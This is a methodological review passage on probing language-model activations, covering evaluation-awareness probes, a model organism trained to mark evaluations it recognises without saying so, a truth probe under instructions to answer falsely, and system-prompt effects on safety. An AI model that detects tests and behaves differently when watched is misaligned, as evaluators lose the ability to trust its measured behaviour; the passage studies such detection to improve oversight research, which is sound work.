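Averaging over framings can make a ranking of models stable, but the ranking may still not measure evaluation awareness. In Kishore's simulated example, language models rated short texts with a reliability of 0.93 and agreed well with human raters, yet they systematically gave longer texts higher scores. This bias did not show up in either the reliability or the agreement.

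The 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset may have a similar problem, because the testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests. Noël trained a classifier on counts of each word, without using a language model's activations, and it separated held-out prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Words like "choice" and "would" predicted testing, and "write" and "message" predicted deployment. Length alone gave 0.595, close to the 0.584 that Nguyen and colleagues had found. Their comparisons with length and special characters were therefore too weak to rule out surface features, because vocabulary predicts the label almost perfectly. This doesn't prove that their probe relied on vocabulary. The classifier's score also isn't comparable with the probe's, because the classifier learned from labelled test prompts and the probe was trained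 without them.

Noël also tested how high a meaningless direction would score, since the score takes the best of many layers and ignores the sign, which puts even a meaningless direction above zero. Using the question pairs that Manek had released, he randomly swapped which answer in each pair counted as the evaluation answer and rebuilt the direction. These scrambled directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while the scrambled directions averaged 0.220 with the instruction in the system prompt and 0.203 with it in the user's message. Of the four models, one scored clearly above its scrambled baseline with the system prompt and two others did with the user's message, but none did with both.

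### The peak layer

The layer with the highest score was even less certain than the score itself. When Noël resampled the test items, the peak moved across 26% of the model's layers at the median and up to 83% in the worst case, or about 7 and 23 layers in a 28-layer model. The peak can move this far because the top of the layer curve is nearly flat. Since the framing stayed fixed, these shifts show how far the peak can move by chance. A shift between prompts would have to be larger than this to show that the prompt moved the peak.

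Noël concludes that this method can't show whether the peak shifts with model size, as Manek reported. That may be slightly too strong, because Manek's Qwen peaks moved from a depth of 0.97 to about 0.02, far more than the typical range of 26%, and two neighbouring sizes agreed at each end. But one case had a range of 83%, so very large jumps can happen by chance, and Manek published a single peak for each model with no estimate of its uncertainty.

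The prompt may also be able to move the peak that far. *Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, an unsigned blog post, points out that earlier studies differed in how they used an instruction telling the model to guess whether a text comes from testing or deployment. According to the post, Nguyen and colleagues included it only when building the probe, while Chaudhary and colleagues also included it when scoring the test prompts. The blogger tried all the combinations on Gemma 3 models. In the 4B model, adding the instruction while building the probe raised the AUROC and moved the best layer from the first to one near the end. In the 1B model, it lowered the AUROC. The shift within the 4B model is about as large as the one Manek attributes to size, but the evidence is weak because the test was informal and the post gives no measure of chance variation.

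### Which claims survive

The upward trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported survived the one correction Noël could apply. Larger models usually have more layers, so the highest score across layers is more likely to be high by chance. When Noël subtracted the score expected from picking the best layer alone, the correlation with model size fell only from +0.600 to +0.561. He couldn't test the trend against scrambled directions or other framings, which would have meant rerunning 15 models of up to 70 billion parameters, so the result has passed only a fairly narrow test. Two of the released score files also seem to have their layers and items swapped, and the sign of a published trend depends on which arrangement is correct. Noël has asked the researchers and doesn't take a side.

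Chaudhary and colleagues' reason for excluding the Qwen models looks weaker after the reanalysis. Small Qwen models had scored surprisingly high, which could have meant they had seen the benchmark in training. In Noël's experiment, small Qwen models outscored large ones under 18 of the 36 framing pairs. Contamination should affect a model regardless of the framing, so a high score under one framing can't establish contamination.

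Noël attributes the opposite trends in the published studies to framing. His experiment shows that framing can reverse a trend, but probably not that it did so in those studies. Manek describes using a set of 203 question pairs from the original study, and so do Chaudhary and colleagues. If the two sets are the same, as they appear to be, the training questions can't explain the disagreement. The use of different models could explain it, as could any differences in chat templates or in the added instruction.

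These criticisms concern the measurement. Noël says the results don't show whether models represent being evaluated, and a model could recognise tests easily even if a probe scores poorly. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) offer a possible example in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. On the HarmBench safety prompts, the symbol appeared in 5.0% of answers. This rose to 94.3% when the system prompt said that the interaction was an evaluation, and the symbol disappeared when the system prompt said that it wasn't.

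The model's output therefore depended heavily on whether the prompt announced a test. But when the prompt didn't say whether it was a test, directions built from contrasting evaluation and deployment prompts barely predicted the symbol, with median AUROCs over four datasets between 0.45 and 0.56. The best linear probe, built from reasoning in which the original model had mentioned a test, reached 0.661. One set of contrasting prompts consisted of 16 short pairs, with prompts such as "You are talking to a real user". These appear to be the same pairs that Heidari and colleagues used to separate benchmark prompts from ordinary conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 in six models. Telling two sources of prompts apart seems easier than predicting which prompts a model will treat as a test.

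The symbol isn't a perfect record of awareness. The model may have learned to produce § after the word "evaluation", much as the retrained Olmo learned to reason after "Chicken". When the prompt didn't announce an evaluation, the symbol's appearance depended mostly on whether the prompt was laid out like a test question, not on the request's apparent intent. The researchers also built the probes on the original model, and the later training may have changed its activations. The 16-pair direction reached an AUROC of 0.931 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, but every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. On the other three datasets, the direction scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

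## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe might detect a request for short answers at layer 2 when it is written as "Brief:" and at layer 11 when it is written as a full instruction. This difference helps explain how the model shortens its answers only if the detected information affects those answers. A high probe score can't establish that, so researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes too.

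### Changing the activations

With activation patching, a researcher could run the model on "Query: Why is the sky blue?" and replace the last token's vector at layer 2 with the corresponding vector from "Brief: Why is the sky blue?" If the answer became shorter, changing that vector would be enough to change the length. Because patching replaces the whole vector, it can't show which part of it mattered. Related interventions include replacing the outputs of lexical task heads and blocking attention to an instruction.

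Adding or removing a single direction is more specific. For a direction v of length 1, the two operations are

adding: h → h + αv

removing: h → h − (h·v)v

Removing the direction v = (1, 0) from the activation h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). If we remove v from every example's activation, a probe with its weights along v gives all the examples the same score. Adding v tests whether the direction can produce the behaviour, and removing it tests whether the model needs that direction to produce the behaviour.

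*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) used the first operation. It estimated one direction for refusals caused by missing knowledge and another for refusals on safety grounds. Adding either direction to prompts the models would otherwise accept generally raised refusal rates, most strongly in Llama. In a matched example, the knowledge direction led to more talk of not knowing, and the safety direction led to more talk of safety.

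Any large enough change can disrupt a model, so researchers compare the result with the effect of changes of similar size in random directions. A null result is also ambiguous, because after a researcher removes the cue's direction from the last token, an attention head in a later layer can copy the cue there again.

### A perfect probe at all 32 layers

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models trained on images use image-related representations when they reason about text. For Chameleon-7B, the researchers compared two text-only tasks: deciding whether a list of moves leads back to the starting point, and evaluating logical expressions. A linear probe on the last prompt token distinguished the tasks perfectly at all 32 layers. The researchers attribute this to vocabulary, since one task uses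 words like "left" and "forward" and the other uses "True" and "False".

They then removed the direction between the average embedding of image tokens and that of text tokens. At layer 5, this lowered accuracy on the navigation task by 27.6 points and raised it on logical expressions by 5.6. At layer 20, it changed navigation accuracy by only 0.8 points. The task probe's accuracy was flat across layers, so it did not predict at which layers the intervention would affect performance.

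The probe detects which task the prompt contains, while the removed direction separates text from images, so the model could still be using the task's identity at layer 20. It is also unclear how much the intervention damaged navigation itself. Accuracy fell from about 41% to about 14% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%, so the model may have stopped giving usable answers.

In a test on another model, BAGEL, Zhang and colleagues probed and partly removed the same direction. At layer 27 of BAGEL's image-understanding pathway, a probe given only the projection onto this direction told the two tasks apart with 73% accuracy. Weakening the direction in layers 21 to 27 did not selectively harm navigation. However, they removed only 30% of the projection in one run and 50% in another, so the model may have used what was left.

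They also trained probes on navigation problems alone, so that the probes could no longer infer the label from vocabulary. At layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, a probe identified whether the moves ended ahead of or behind the start with 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. This result is much better evidence of spatial information than the perfect score.

### The same cue with opposite effects

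A cue can be equally decodable in models that respond to it in opposite ways. Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Code Better*, gave code models programming problems either as they were or after a comment telling the model to think step by step before implementing. In all four small models, probes on the final token could detect the comment with more than 90% accuracy by layers 1 to 4. Its effect on the share of problems solved in the HumanEval benchmark varied widely:

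| Model | Without comment | With comment | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, base | 9.8% | 23.2% | +13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 64.6% | 49.4% | −15.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, base | 9.1% | 6.7% | −2.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, instruction-tuned | 67.7% | 65.9% | −1.8 |

The DeepSeek changes are small enough to be chance. The early onset therefore predicted neither the size nor the sign of the effect.

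Ghoshal and colleagues conclude that the same internal signal drives different behaviour depending on how the model was trained, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. The signals may differ between models, because each model had its own probe, and they may not drive behaviour, because the researchers did not intervene on the activations. The other prompts had no comment, so the probes may have detected the presence of a comment rather than its content.

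Part of the drop in the instruction-tuned Qwen model's pass rate came from longer answers. Their average length rose from 227 to 339 tokens, and the share that hit the 512-token limit before completing any code rose from 1.2% to 9.1%. None of the answers cut off this way passed, and the researchers estimate that they account for about a third of the drop. Among the remaining answers, the pass rate still fell from 66.7% to 52.3%. A probe on the last token of the prompt reads the activations before the model starts its answer. In the 14-billion-parameter version, the comment made no significant difference.

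### Which parts of a probe direction matter

A probe direction can combine information that strongly affects the output with information that hardly does. Tiwari and colleagues examined a truth direction at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using prompts that told the model to judge factual statements incorrectly. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few active features from a large set (16,384 here):

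h ≈ Σ f_i d_i, so w·h ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i)

Here d_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is how active it is. The researchers ranked the features by their alignment with the probe, |w·d_i|, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each one. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. They then removed 16 features at a time:

| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in probe score |
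|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13% | 0.05 |
| High only in the probe ranking | 6% | 0.24 |
| Random | 1% | about 0 |

Removing 54 features from the top of both rankings flipped 27% of answers. Neither sensitivity nor alignment alone was a good guide to which features mattered, since removing the 16 features with the highest sensitivity flipped only 5.4% and removing the 16 best-aligned features flipped only 6.1%. Removing 16 features chosen for both alignment and activity flipped 17.6%. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1%, so the direction did affect the output. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the researchers chose features on half the statements and tested them on the other half (12.2% against 8.5%).

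The shared features probably don't represent the instruction to deceive. If they did, removing them should have made the answers more truthful, but accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Of the 90 answers that changed, 86 went from "True" to "False", so the features seem to push the model towards saying "True", whether or not that is correct. The study covers one layer of one model, so results may differ for other probes.

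### System prompts and the geometry of activations

Another approach is to measure how much a prompt rearranges the activations. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, did this for 20 system prompts and 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). For one query and one layer, let X hold the activations without a system prompt, with one row per token, and let Y hold the activations with one. After subtracting each column's mean,

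CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes an equivalent calculation: take the centred inner products between every pair of rows in X, do the same for Y, and compute the cosine similarity between the two sets. CKA therefore compares how the tokens lie relative to one another.

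Usama and Chang averaged CKA over 100 queries and counted a layer as changed if the average fell below 0.95. These are the average shares of changed layers in the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters:

| Category | Example | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a Shakespearean actor. Respond in iambic pentameter." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
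| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

The difference between safety and minimal prompts was not statistically significant. Yet a probe could identify the prompt's category at every layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8%, compared with 21% by chance. Usama and Chang conclude that models encode safety prompts but do not deeply act on them. They suggest this is why users can get around such prompts so easily.

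### What CKA leaves out

The probe and CKA measure different parts of the change. Suppose three tokens have the activations (0, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0), and a system prompt adds (0, 3) to each. Subtracting the column means gives (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0) both with and without the prompt, so CKA is exactly 1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that CKA discards any shift of the whole set of points. But Usama and Chang's probe used the difference between the activations with and without the prompt, which in this example is the (0, 3) that CKA discards. If a later layer depends on the second entry, this shift could still change the model's answer.

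The probe may also have learned little about safety. The data contained only 19 fixed prompts, each paired with 100 queries, so the probe could classify the prompts by recognising individual sentences. The safety category included a prompt telling the model it had no restrictions, so a probe could identify the category perfectly without distinguishing a restriction from its opposite.

Usama and Chang also found that restrictive and permissive prompts had almost the same CKA profile across layers (an average correlation of 0.997) and inferred that the two kinds of prompt engage nearly identical pathways. However, a small push towards refusal would lower CKA by practically the same amount as an equal push towards compliance. Their own analysis shows that the first-order terms cancel, so the score falls with the square of the change. By their bound, a 10% change in the centred activations lowers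 CKA by at most about 0.02, too little for the layer to count as changed.

The choice of queries matters even more. All 100 were general questions involving facts, reasoning, creative writing and so on. A model told to refuse requests about hacking has nothing to refuse when the user wants a poem, so it might show almost no change even if it followed the prompt perfectly. Similarly, in Jayabahu's game, from layer 16 on, the wording of the instruction to deceive had a larger effect on rival trials, where the instruction called for a lie, than on ally trials. Harmful queries would be a much better test of whether models act on safety prompts.

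The study's interventions don't establish whether the model uses what the probe reads. In 16 of the 17 models, restoring the no-prompt activations at the five layers with the lowest CKA changed the output more than restoring them at the five with the highest. But the researchers tested this on ten coding problems and scored only how many lines looked like code. In nine of the models, CKA fell most steeply in the last 6% of the network. Restoring activations so close to the output is likely to have a large effect anyway, because few later layers remain where attention could bring back the system prompt's information.

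Other evidence suggests that models act on safety prompts, partly through shifts in their representations. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) examined the last token's representation at the top layer. Safety prompts moved harmful and harmless queries in similar directions, usually partly towards refusal, and raised the overall probability of refusing. They did not make the two groups noticeably easier to separate. Usama and Chang's version of CKA wouldn't completely remove this shift, because it is shared across queries rather than across all the tokens of one query. But the last token is only one row of the matrix, so changing it could easily have little effect on the score.

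In Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, the behavioural results have a similar pattern. The researchers gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts. They measured how well each model's refusals separated the two kinds of request (d′) and how reluctant it was to refuse at all (the criterion, c):

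d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures how well the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The criterion, c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2, measures its overall reluctance to refuse. Here H is the share of unsafe requests refused, F is the share of safe requests refused, and z is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. The average c was 0.302 for prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.553 for those that emphasised answering. If d′ were 2.4 in both cases, lowering c from 0.553 to 0.302 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82%, and of safe ones from 4% to 7%. The prompts had much smaller and less consistent effects on d′.

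All 13 models were more likely to refuse under the refusal prompts, including Qwen2.5-72B, in which Usama and Chang's safety prompts changed only 5.1% of layers. The two studies used different prompts, so this result doesn't directly contradict theirs, but it makes "not acted on" hard to defend as a general claim about safety prompts.

A low CKA score can also mislead. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can lower the score between otherwise identical representations. Usama and Chang's data show that persona and format prompts rearrange a query's tokens far more than safety prompts do, but they don't show how much each prompt affects the model's decisions.

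### From one prompt's activations to another's

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, measured the parts of the change that CKA ignores as well as those it detects. They gave a model the same texts or images under two prompts, such as "What topic is this text about?" (A) and "What emotion does this text express?" (B). At each layer, they looked for one map that would turn the last token's activation under A into its activation under B for every text. They tried five kinds of map, each more flexible than the one before:

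| Map | Formula | Can it change CKA between texts? |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | x + b | no |
| Rotation or reflection, with uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | no |
| Rotation, with separate scaling of each axis | b + (x − a)QD | yes |
| Affine (any linear mixing, plus a shift) | b + (x − a)M | yes |
| Nonlinear (a small neural network) | b + g(x − a) | yes |

They fitted the maps on some of the texts and tested them on the rest. If RSS₀ is the squared distance between the two sets of activations and RSS_k is what remains after applying map k, then the map explains

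R²_k = (RSS₀ − RSS_k) / RSS₀

For example, if the squared distance is 100 and a shift reduces it to 40, the shift accounts for 60% of the distance. If an affine map reduces it to 15, its added flexibility accounts for another 25%.

Across three language models and three vision-language models, the shift explained the largest share of the change. It dominated in early layers and remained substantial throughout. The more flexible maps explained smaller additional shares, mostly from the middle layers onwards, with the largest near the end. OPT-2.7B was a partial exception because the shift explained less of the change in its early layers than in those of Llama 3 and Qwen3.

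The change being explained was tiny in early layers, where the squared distance between prompts was between 0.0001 and 0.01 of the activations' squared size. At the top, it was between 0.1 and 1. This fits the account in which attention first copies to the last token a faint trace of the prompt's words that is nearly the same whatever text follows, and later layers combine the request with the text.

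Cheng and Kriegeskorte also checked how much the maps depended on wording by fitting them to paraphrases of the emotion question and testing them on activations under the original question. In Llama-3-8B, these maps did almost as well as those fitted to the original, except in the earliest layers. In the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision, a similar test with questions about artistic style worked mainly in deeper layers. So the early shift partly reflects the exact words of the prompt, while later changes depend more on its meaning.

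### Whether the maps reproduce the behaviour

To test the maps causally, the researchers ran the model under prompt A, replaced the last token's activation at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model continue. A shift alone moved the answers substantially towards those expected under prompt B, and the more flexible maps brought them closer. The affine map was the simplest to nearly recover how the texts were arranged under B, and the nonlinear map added comparatively little.

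In some examples from LLaVA-OneVision, prompt A asked for the capital of France and prompt B asked how many people were in the image. Without an intervention, the model answered "Paris" to prompt A. After the shift at layer 22 of 28, it answered "two" in almost every listed example, even when the image contained nobody. The shift had changed the type of answer without tying it to the image. Adding a rotation and uniform scaling gave counts that varied between images. For five of the seven images, the count matched the one the model gave when the researchers copied in its actual activation under prompt B.

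Both of those maps changed the answers, although neither can change CKA between images. This is direct evidence that a prompt's effect on behaviour can depend on changes that CKA doesn't measure. The maps describe the difference between the resulting activations. The evidence doesn't show that the model applies such a map, because under prompt B it computes the activation through attention and MLPs over many layers.

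### Early onset with a cue, late onset with an instruction

A bare cue that adds the same small vector to every prompt will have an early onset, because a linear probe can easily detect a consistent shift, but the model may not start using the cue until much later. Removing the shift at layer 2 wouldn't show which layer uses it. If the answers stayed short, attention might have copied the cue again in a later layer. If they became longer, the information must have passed through layer 2, but a later layer could still have determined the length. In the study of language-switching triggers, for example, restoring the trigger's embeddings before any layer had run was enough to recover the whole effect.

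With a full instruction, patching can change the model's behaviour at layers before the probe's onset. Information about the separate words of "do not be lengthy" may reach the last token several layers before an MLP combines it into a form that a linear probe can read. Patching the last token at one of those layers would transfer this information, and later layers could still combine it and shorten the answer.

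The probe's onset can therefore come before the model starts to use the cue, but after it starts to use the instruction. Suppose the onset is at layer 2 for "Brief:" and layer 11 for the instruction, but patching the last token starts to shorten answers at layer 7 for both. The nine-layer gap would then reflect how easily a probe can read each request, and would not show that the model acts on the cue earlier.

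## How to test whether the layer really moved

Before concluding that a behaviour has moved to a different layer, a researcher has to rule out simpler explanations for a gap in onset, mainly that the probe is detecting the wording or the question. Researchers have used most of the controls this requires, though usually not together, and one experiment on brief answers can include all the necessary controls.

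### The prompts and the labels

The experiment uses a chat model with 32 layers and 400 questions, some of which invite short answers and some long ones. Each question appears after 24 different openings, six from each prompt family:

| Prompt family | Examples of openings |
|---|---|
| Bare cue | "Brief." or "Concise." |
| Full instruction | "Reply in one short sentence." or "Do not give a long answer." |
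| Demonstration prompt | Two questions with one-line answers, a different pair in each opening |
| No request | "Here is a question." or "This one came in today." |

The question follows the opening in the form "Question: Why is the sky blue? Answer:", so every prompt ends with the same tokens and the probe can read the same position in all of them. Six openings per family may be too few, because ranking models by evaluation awareness required at least nine framing pairs.

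The model answers all 9,600 prompts. In every family, an answer counts as short if it has at most 30 words, whatever the prompt asked for. The researcher also has to check that every answer is complete. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, found that token limits had cut off some responses, and had to raise the limits and repeat the analysis. Hidden reasoning can use up part of the token limit, so a long answer might stop after a few words and look short.

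### Crossing answer length with wording

Some openings will produce short answers much more often than others. These are invented counts for one opening from each family:

| Opening | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Brief." | 300 | 100 |
| "Reply in one short sentence." | 340 | 60 |
| Two short examples | 260 | 140 |
| "Here is a question." | 80 | 320 |

If the researcher pooled the prompts with "Brief." and "Here is a question.", a probe that recognised only the opening would have an AUROC of 0.78 for answer length. To remove this advantage, the researcher weights the training examples so that short and long answers count equally within each opening. After "Brief.", for example, each long answer counts three times as much as each short one. The researcher then computes the test AUROC separately for each opening and averages the results. Every comparison is between two prompts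 with the same opening, so a probe that recognises only the opening gets exactly 0.5.

Crossing format with context also stopped Devbunova's probe from classifying most rewritten user requests as tests. But it doesn't remove the influence of the question. "What is the capital of France?" will get a short answer after almost any opening, and a probe could learn to recognise questions like that.

### When nearly every answer is short

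A strong instruction might produce 390 short answers and 10 long ones. The weights would then make those 10 count as much as the other 390 combined, so the probe would learn mostly about 10 unusual questions.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied whether a model that doesn't know an answer will refuse or confabulate, which means confidently giving a wrong answer. On questions about events after its training cutoff, Llama 3.2 3B refused 475 of the 487 times it failed to answer correctly. Always predicting a refusal would be right in 97.5% of these cases, and Kazei judged the 12 confabulations too few for a clean test of whether changing the activations changed the behaviour.

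Adding examples of the more common behaviour hardly reduces the uncertainty in AUROC. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about ±0.12 with 12 examples of the rarer behaviour, even with far more examples of the common one. With 100 examples of each, the margin is about ±0.06.

The simplest remedy is to add questions that invite long answers, such as "Describe each stage of a frog's life", to every family. The researcher could also change the 30-word limit for all families, or predict the number of words instead of a short or long label. Weakening the instruction is riskier because it changes what the experiment is about. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) describes an extreme version of this trade-off, in which Qwen3-8B had to decide when to speak up in a group conversation. Without written-out reasoning, the model spoke at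 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Reasoning reduced this to 23.2%, but also changed how the model reached its decision.

If none of these remedies works, the paper should not report a behavioural onset for that family. A probe could still find the layer at which the *request* becomes decodable, but that layer isn't comparable to the onset of short answers in another family, because the two are measured with different labels.

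### Holding out wordings as well as questions

For each test, the researcher holds out one opening and 80 of the 400 questions. They train the probe on the family's other five openings with the remaining 320 questions, then test it only on the held-out opening with the held-out questions. Repeating this for every combination gives each opening its own layer curve.

This is much harder than a random split. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.998 on data like their training data. When the researchers left out one of 29 datasets at a time, the best type of probe averaged 0.918 on the omitted datasets that contained both classes. One nonlinear probe averaged 0.844 within these datasets, but its AUROC was only 0.747 when the researchers pooled its scores across them. It often ranked examples correctly within a dataset, but its scores weren't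 comparable across datasets, which is another reason to compute the AUROC within each opening.

Tsatsos held out whole types of prompt when testing probes for harmful requests. The test prompts came in contrasting pairs, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Each harmless type shared its alarming words with a harmful one, so he held out both together. When testing a probe for brevity, it would make sense to hold out "Reply in one short sentence." and "Reply in one brief sentence." together, because the openings are nearly identical.

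Mixing data sources can also inflate a probe's score. In Mendi and Bent's data, the moments for speaking came from reconstructed scenarios, while many of the silent moments came from ordinary background dialogue, so a probe could succeed by telling the two sources apart. When they tested within one type of scenario at a time, the probe's AUROC was 0.664 before the model started reasoning, close to the 0.631 of a text-only classifier, and 0.976 after the reasoning.

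A held-out family test trains one probe per layer on three families and scores it on the fourth. If cues have an early onset with probes trained on cues but a late onset when cues are the held-out family, the early signal is probably specific to cues.

### What the text alone can predict

A text-only classifier is trained and tested on the same prompts as the probe but uses only their text. Kazei trained several for Qwen3-1.7B, with features such as the question's vocabulary, its length and any year it mentioned. They classified whether a question was about something after the training cutoff with 94.0% to 95.2% accuracy. The activation probe reached 98.2%, only 3 points more than the best of them. In predicting whether the model would refuse or confabulate, the probe beat the best text classifier by 7.4 points.

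Accuracy for the cutoff was high from early layers on, while accuracy for refusal rose through the network and peaked at the last layer. The early onset for the cutoff is weak evidence about the model, because the year in the question is almost enough to determine the answer.

All 147 of Qwen's refusals were to questions about events after the cutoff, so a probe for refusal could also score better by detecting whether a question is about such events. Within those questions, the probe beat the best text classifier by 9.6 points. Part of such a lead can come from selection, because Kazei chose the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four text classifiers. Even with no real signal, this would give the probe a slight lead on average.

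The text classifier has to be strong. Tsatsos's best classifier used sequences of three to five characters and had an AUROC of 0.728 on held-out prompt types, compared with 0.679 for single words and 0.508 for prompt length. The probes scored 0.878 to 0.931. On a second test set, the probes beat the text classifier by 0.03 to 0.20, so even a good baseline needs testing on more than one source of prompts.

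### A small model as a baseline

Jalal-Kamali used a small language model as a second baseline because word counts can't capture all of a prompt's content. He gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 requests that conflicted mildly with common values, such as a message with an unkind premise. Llama asked for clarification on 42 and answered the other 58. A probe on the last prompt token predicted which it would do with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.87 (the average accuracy across the two classes, so chance is 0.5).

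The same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, which had produced none of these responses, reached 0.72. Some requests were more ambiguous than others, and a small model's activations can reflect that. Jalal-Kamali notes that the larger model may also represent the same prompt in more detail, so the 15-point gap can't be attributed entirely to the larger model's decision.

This baseline affects the onset as well as the peak. The 70B model's accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0, 0.74 at layer 20 and at least 0.83 from layer 36. A threshold of 0.70 would put the onset at or before layer 20, where accuracy is only slightly higher than the small model's.

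In the brevity experiment, the small model would process all 9,600 prompts, and its probes would predict the *large* model's answer lengths. If the AUROC at a layer of the large model doesn't clearly exceed the small model's best, it is weak evidence that the large model has determined its answer's length at that layer.

### Labels that mean nothing

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019. As Noël summarises the method, the researcher randomises the labels, scores the probe on the real and random labels, and reports the difference as selectivity. Plotting selectivity instead of accuracy can change the shape of a layer curve. In Li and Subramani's results for Gemma-2-2B, accuracy on dictionary forms fell between the embedding layer and halfway through the model, but accuracy on random labels fell further, so selectivity rose from about 3 points to 13.

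A related check is to shuffle the labels among the examples and repeat the whole analysis, including any choice of layer. Jalal-Kamali did this 200 times per layer. From layer 16 onwards, accuracy was higher with the real labels than in any of the 200 shuffled runs. Mendi and Bent's probe for five types of scenario should have scored 0.20 by chance but reached about 0.29 with shuffled labels, so it isn't enough to assume a theoretical chance level. In the brevity experiment, the researcher should shuffle labels only among examples with the same opening, so that each opening keeps its own proportion of short answers.

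Real labels unrelated to the behaviour can also serve as controls. Tsatsos used them to judge how far the direction for harmful requests had rotated between base models and their distilled successors. He built 38 directions from labels unrelated to harm, such as whether the prompt began with "How", and most rotated by similar amounts. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the one for harm in all four model families. A brevity study can likewise measure the onset for "the question begins with How". If instructions also delay that onset by six layers, the delay probably affects any information on its way to the last token and has little to do with brevity.

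### Negated texts

Negated texts can show whether a probe's average score rises whenever a prompt contains "brief", which within-opening tests can't show because they ignore differences between openings. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, trained probes on Gemma 4 12B to detect the motives a text attributes to someone. They wrote versions of 70 everyday events, one for each of four motives, so the event couldn't reveal the label. For the motive of harming someone, they added versions that denied it and versions that denied a kind motive before stating the harmful one.

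A layer qualified for this motive only if it met three conditions. The probe's AUROC had to be at least 0.8 on events it hadn't trained on. Adding an irrelevant sentence about something happening on a Tuesday afternoon had to change the average reading by less than 0.2, on a scale where 0 is the average for texts stating the opposite motive and 1 is the average for texts stating the motive itself. The average for texts denying the motive had to stay below 0.5. Of the layers tested, those from 27 to 45 of 48 qualified.

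To test a probe trained to decode brevity, the researcher could apply it to prompts that begin "Do not be brief." and to questions about a lawyer's brief. If the average score at layer 2 moves towards "short" but the answers don't get shorter, the layer-2 probe is detecting the word "brief".

### Subtracting each opening's mean

A probe can also miss information that is present. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) made ten versions of each arithmetic question that differed in one digit. At the last prompt token, ordinary probes identified the digit only 12% to 27% of the time (chance is 10%). Merin then subtracted the average activation of each set of ten, which removed everything the versions had in common. Probes trained on what was left identified the digit 79% to 88% of the time on average in three models, and more often in a fourth. This method needs all ten versions of a question,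 so it can show that the digit is present but can't decode it from a new prompt on its own.

A later onset after instructions could mean only that varied wording makes the same signal harder for a probe to find. Researchers can reduce this problem by subtracting each training opening's mean activation before fitting the probe. The test opening doesn't need this step, because subtracting the same vector from all its prompts can't change how the probe ranks them.

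The mean subtracted from each opening's activations should give short and long answers equal weight. Suppose short answers shift the activation by δ relative to long ones. Subtracting the equally weighted mean puts short answers at +0.5δ and long ones at −0.5δ for every opening. With an ordinary mean, short answers would be at +0.25δ after "Brief.", where 75% of answers are short, and at +0.8δ after "Here is a question.", where 20% are.

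More training data can also make a probe more accurate. In Qwen2.5-7B, Merin's best ordinary probe decoded the digit correctly 43% of the time after training on 5,249 questions and 52% after 45,249. Each family should have the same number of training prompts, and similar numbers of prompts with the rarer answer length, or the family with more data may appear to have an earlier onset.

### Choosing a layer inside the training data

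If a researcher tries all 32 layers on the test prompts and reports the best, the score will be too high. Tsatsos avoided this by dividing the prompts into eight groups and omitting one at a time. For each omitted group:

1. Take the seven training groups and, at every layer, fit a simple probe on six of them and score it on the seventh.
2. Repeat this until each of the seven has been the one left out.
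3. Choose the layer with the best average score.
4. Train the final probe at that layer on all seven groups, and score it once on the omitted group.

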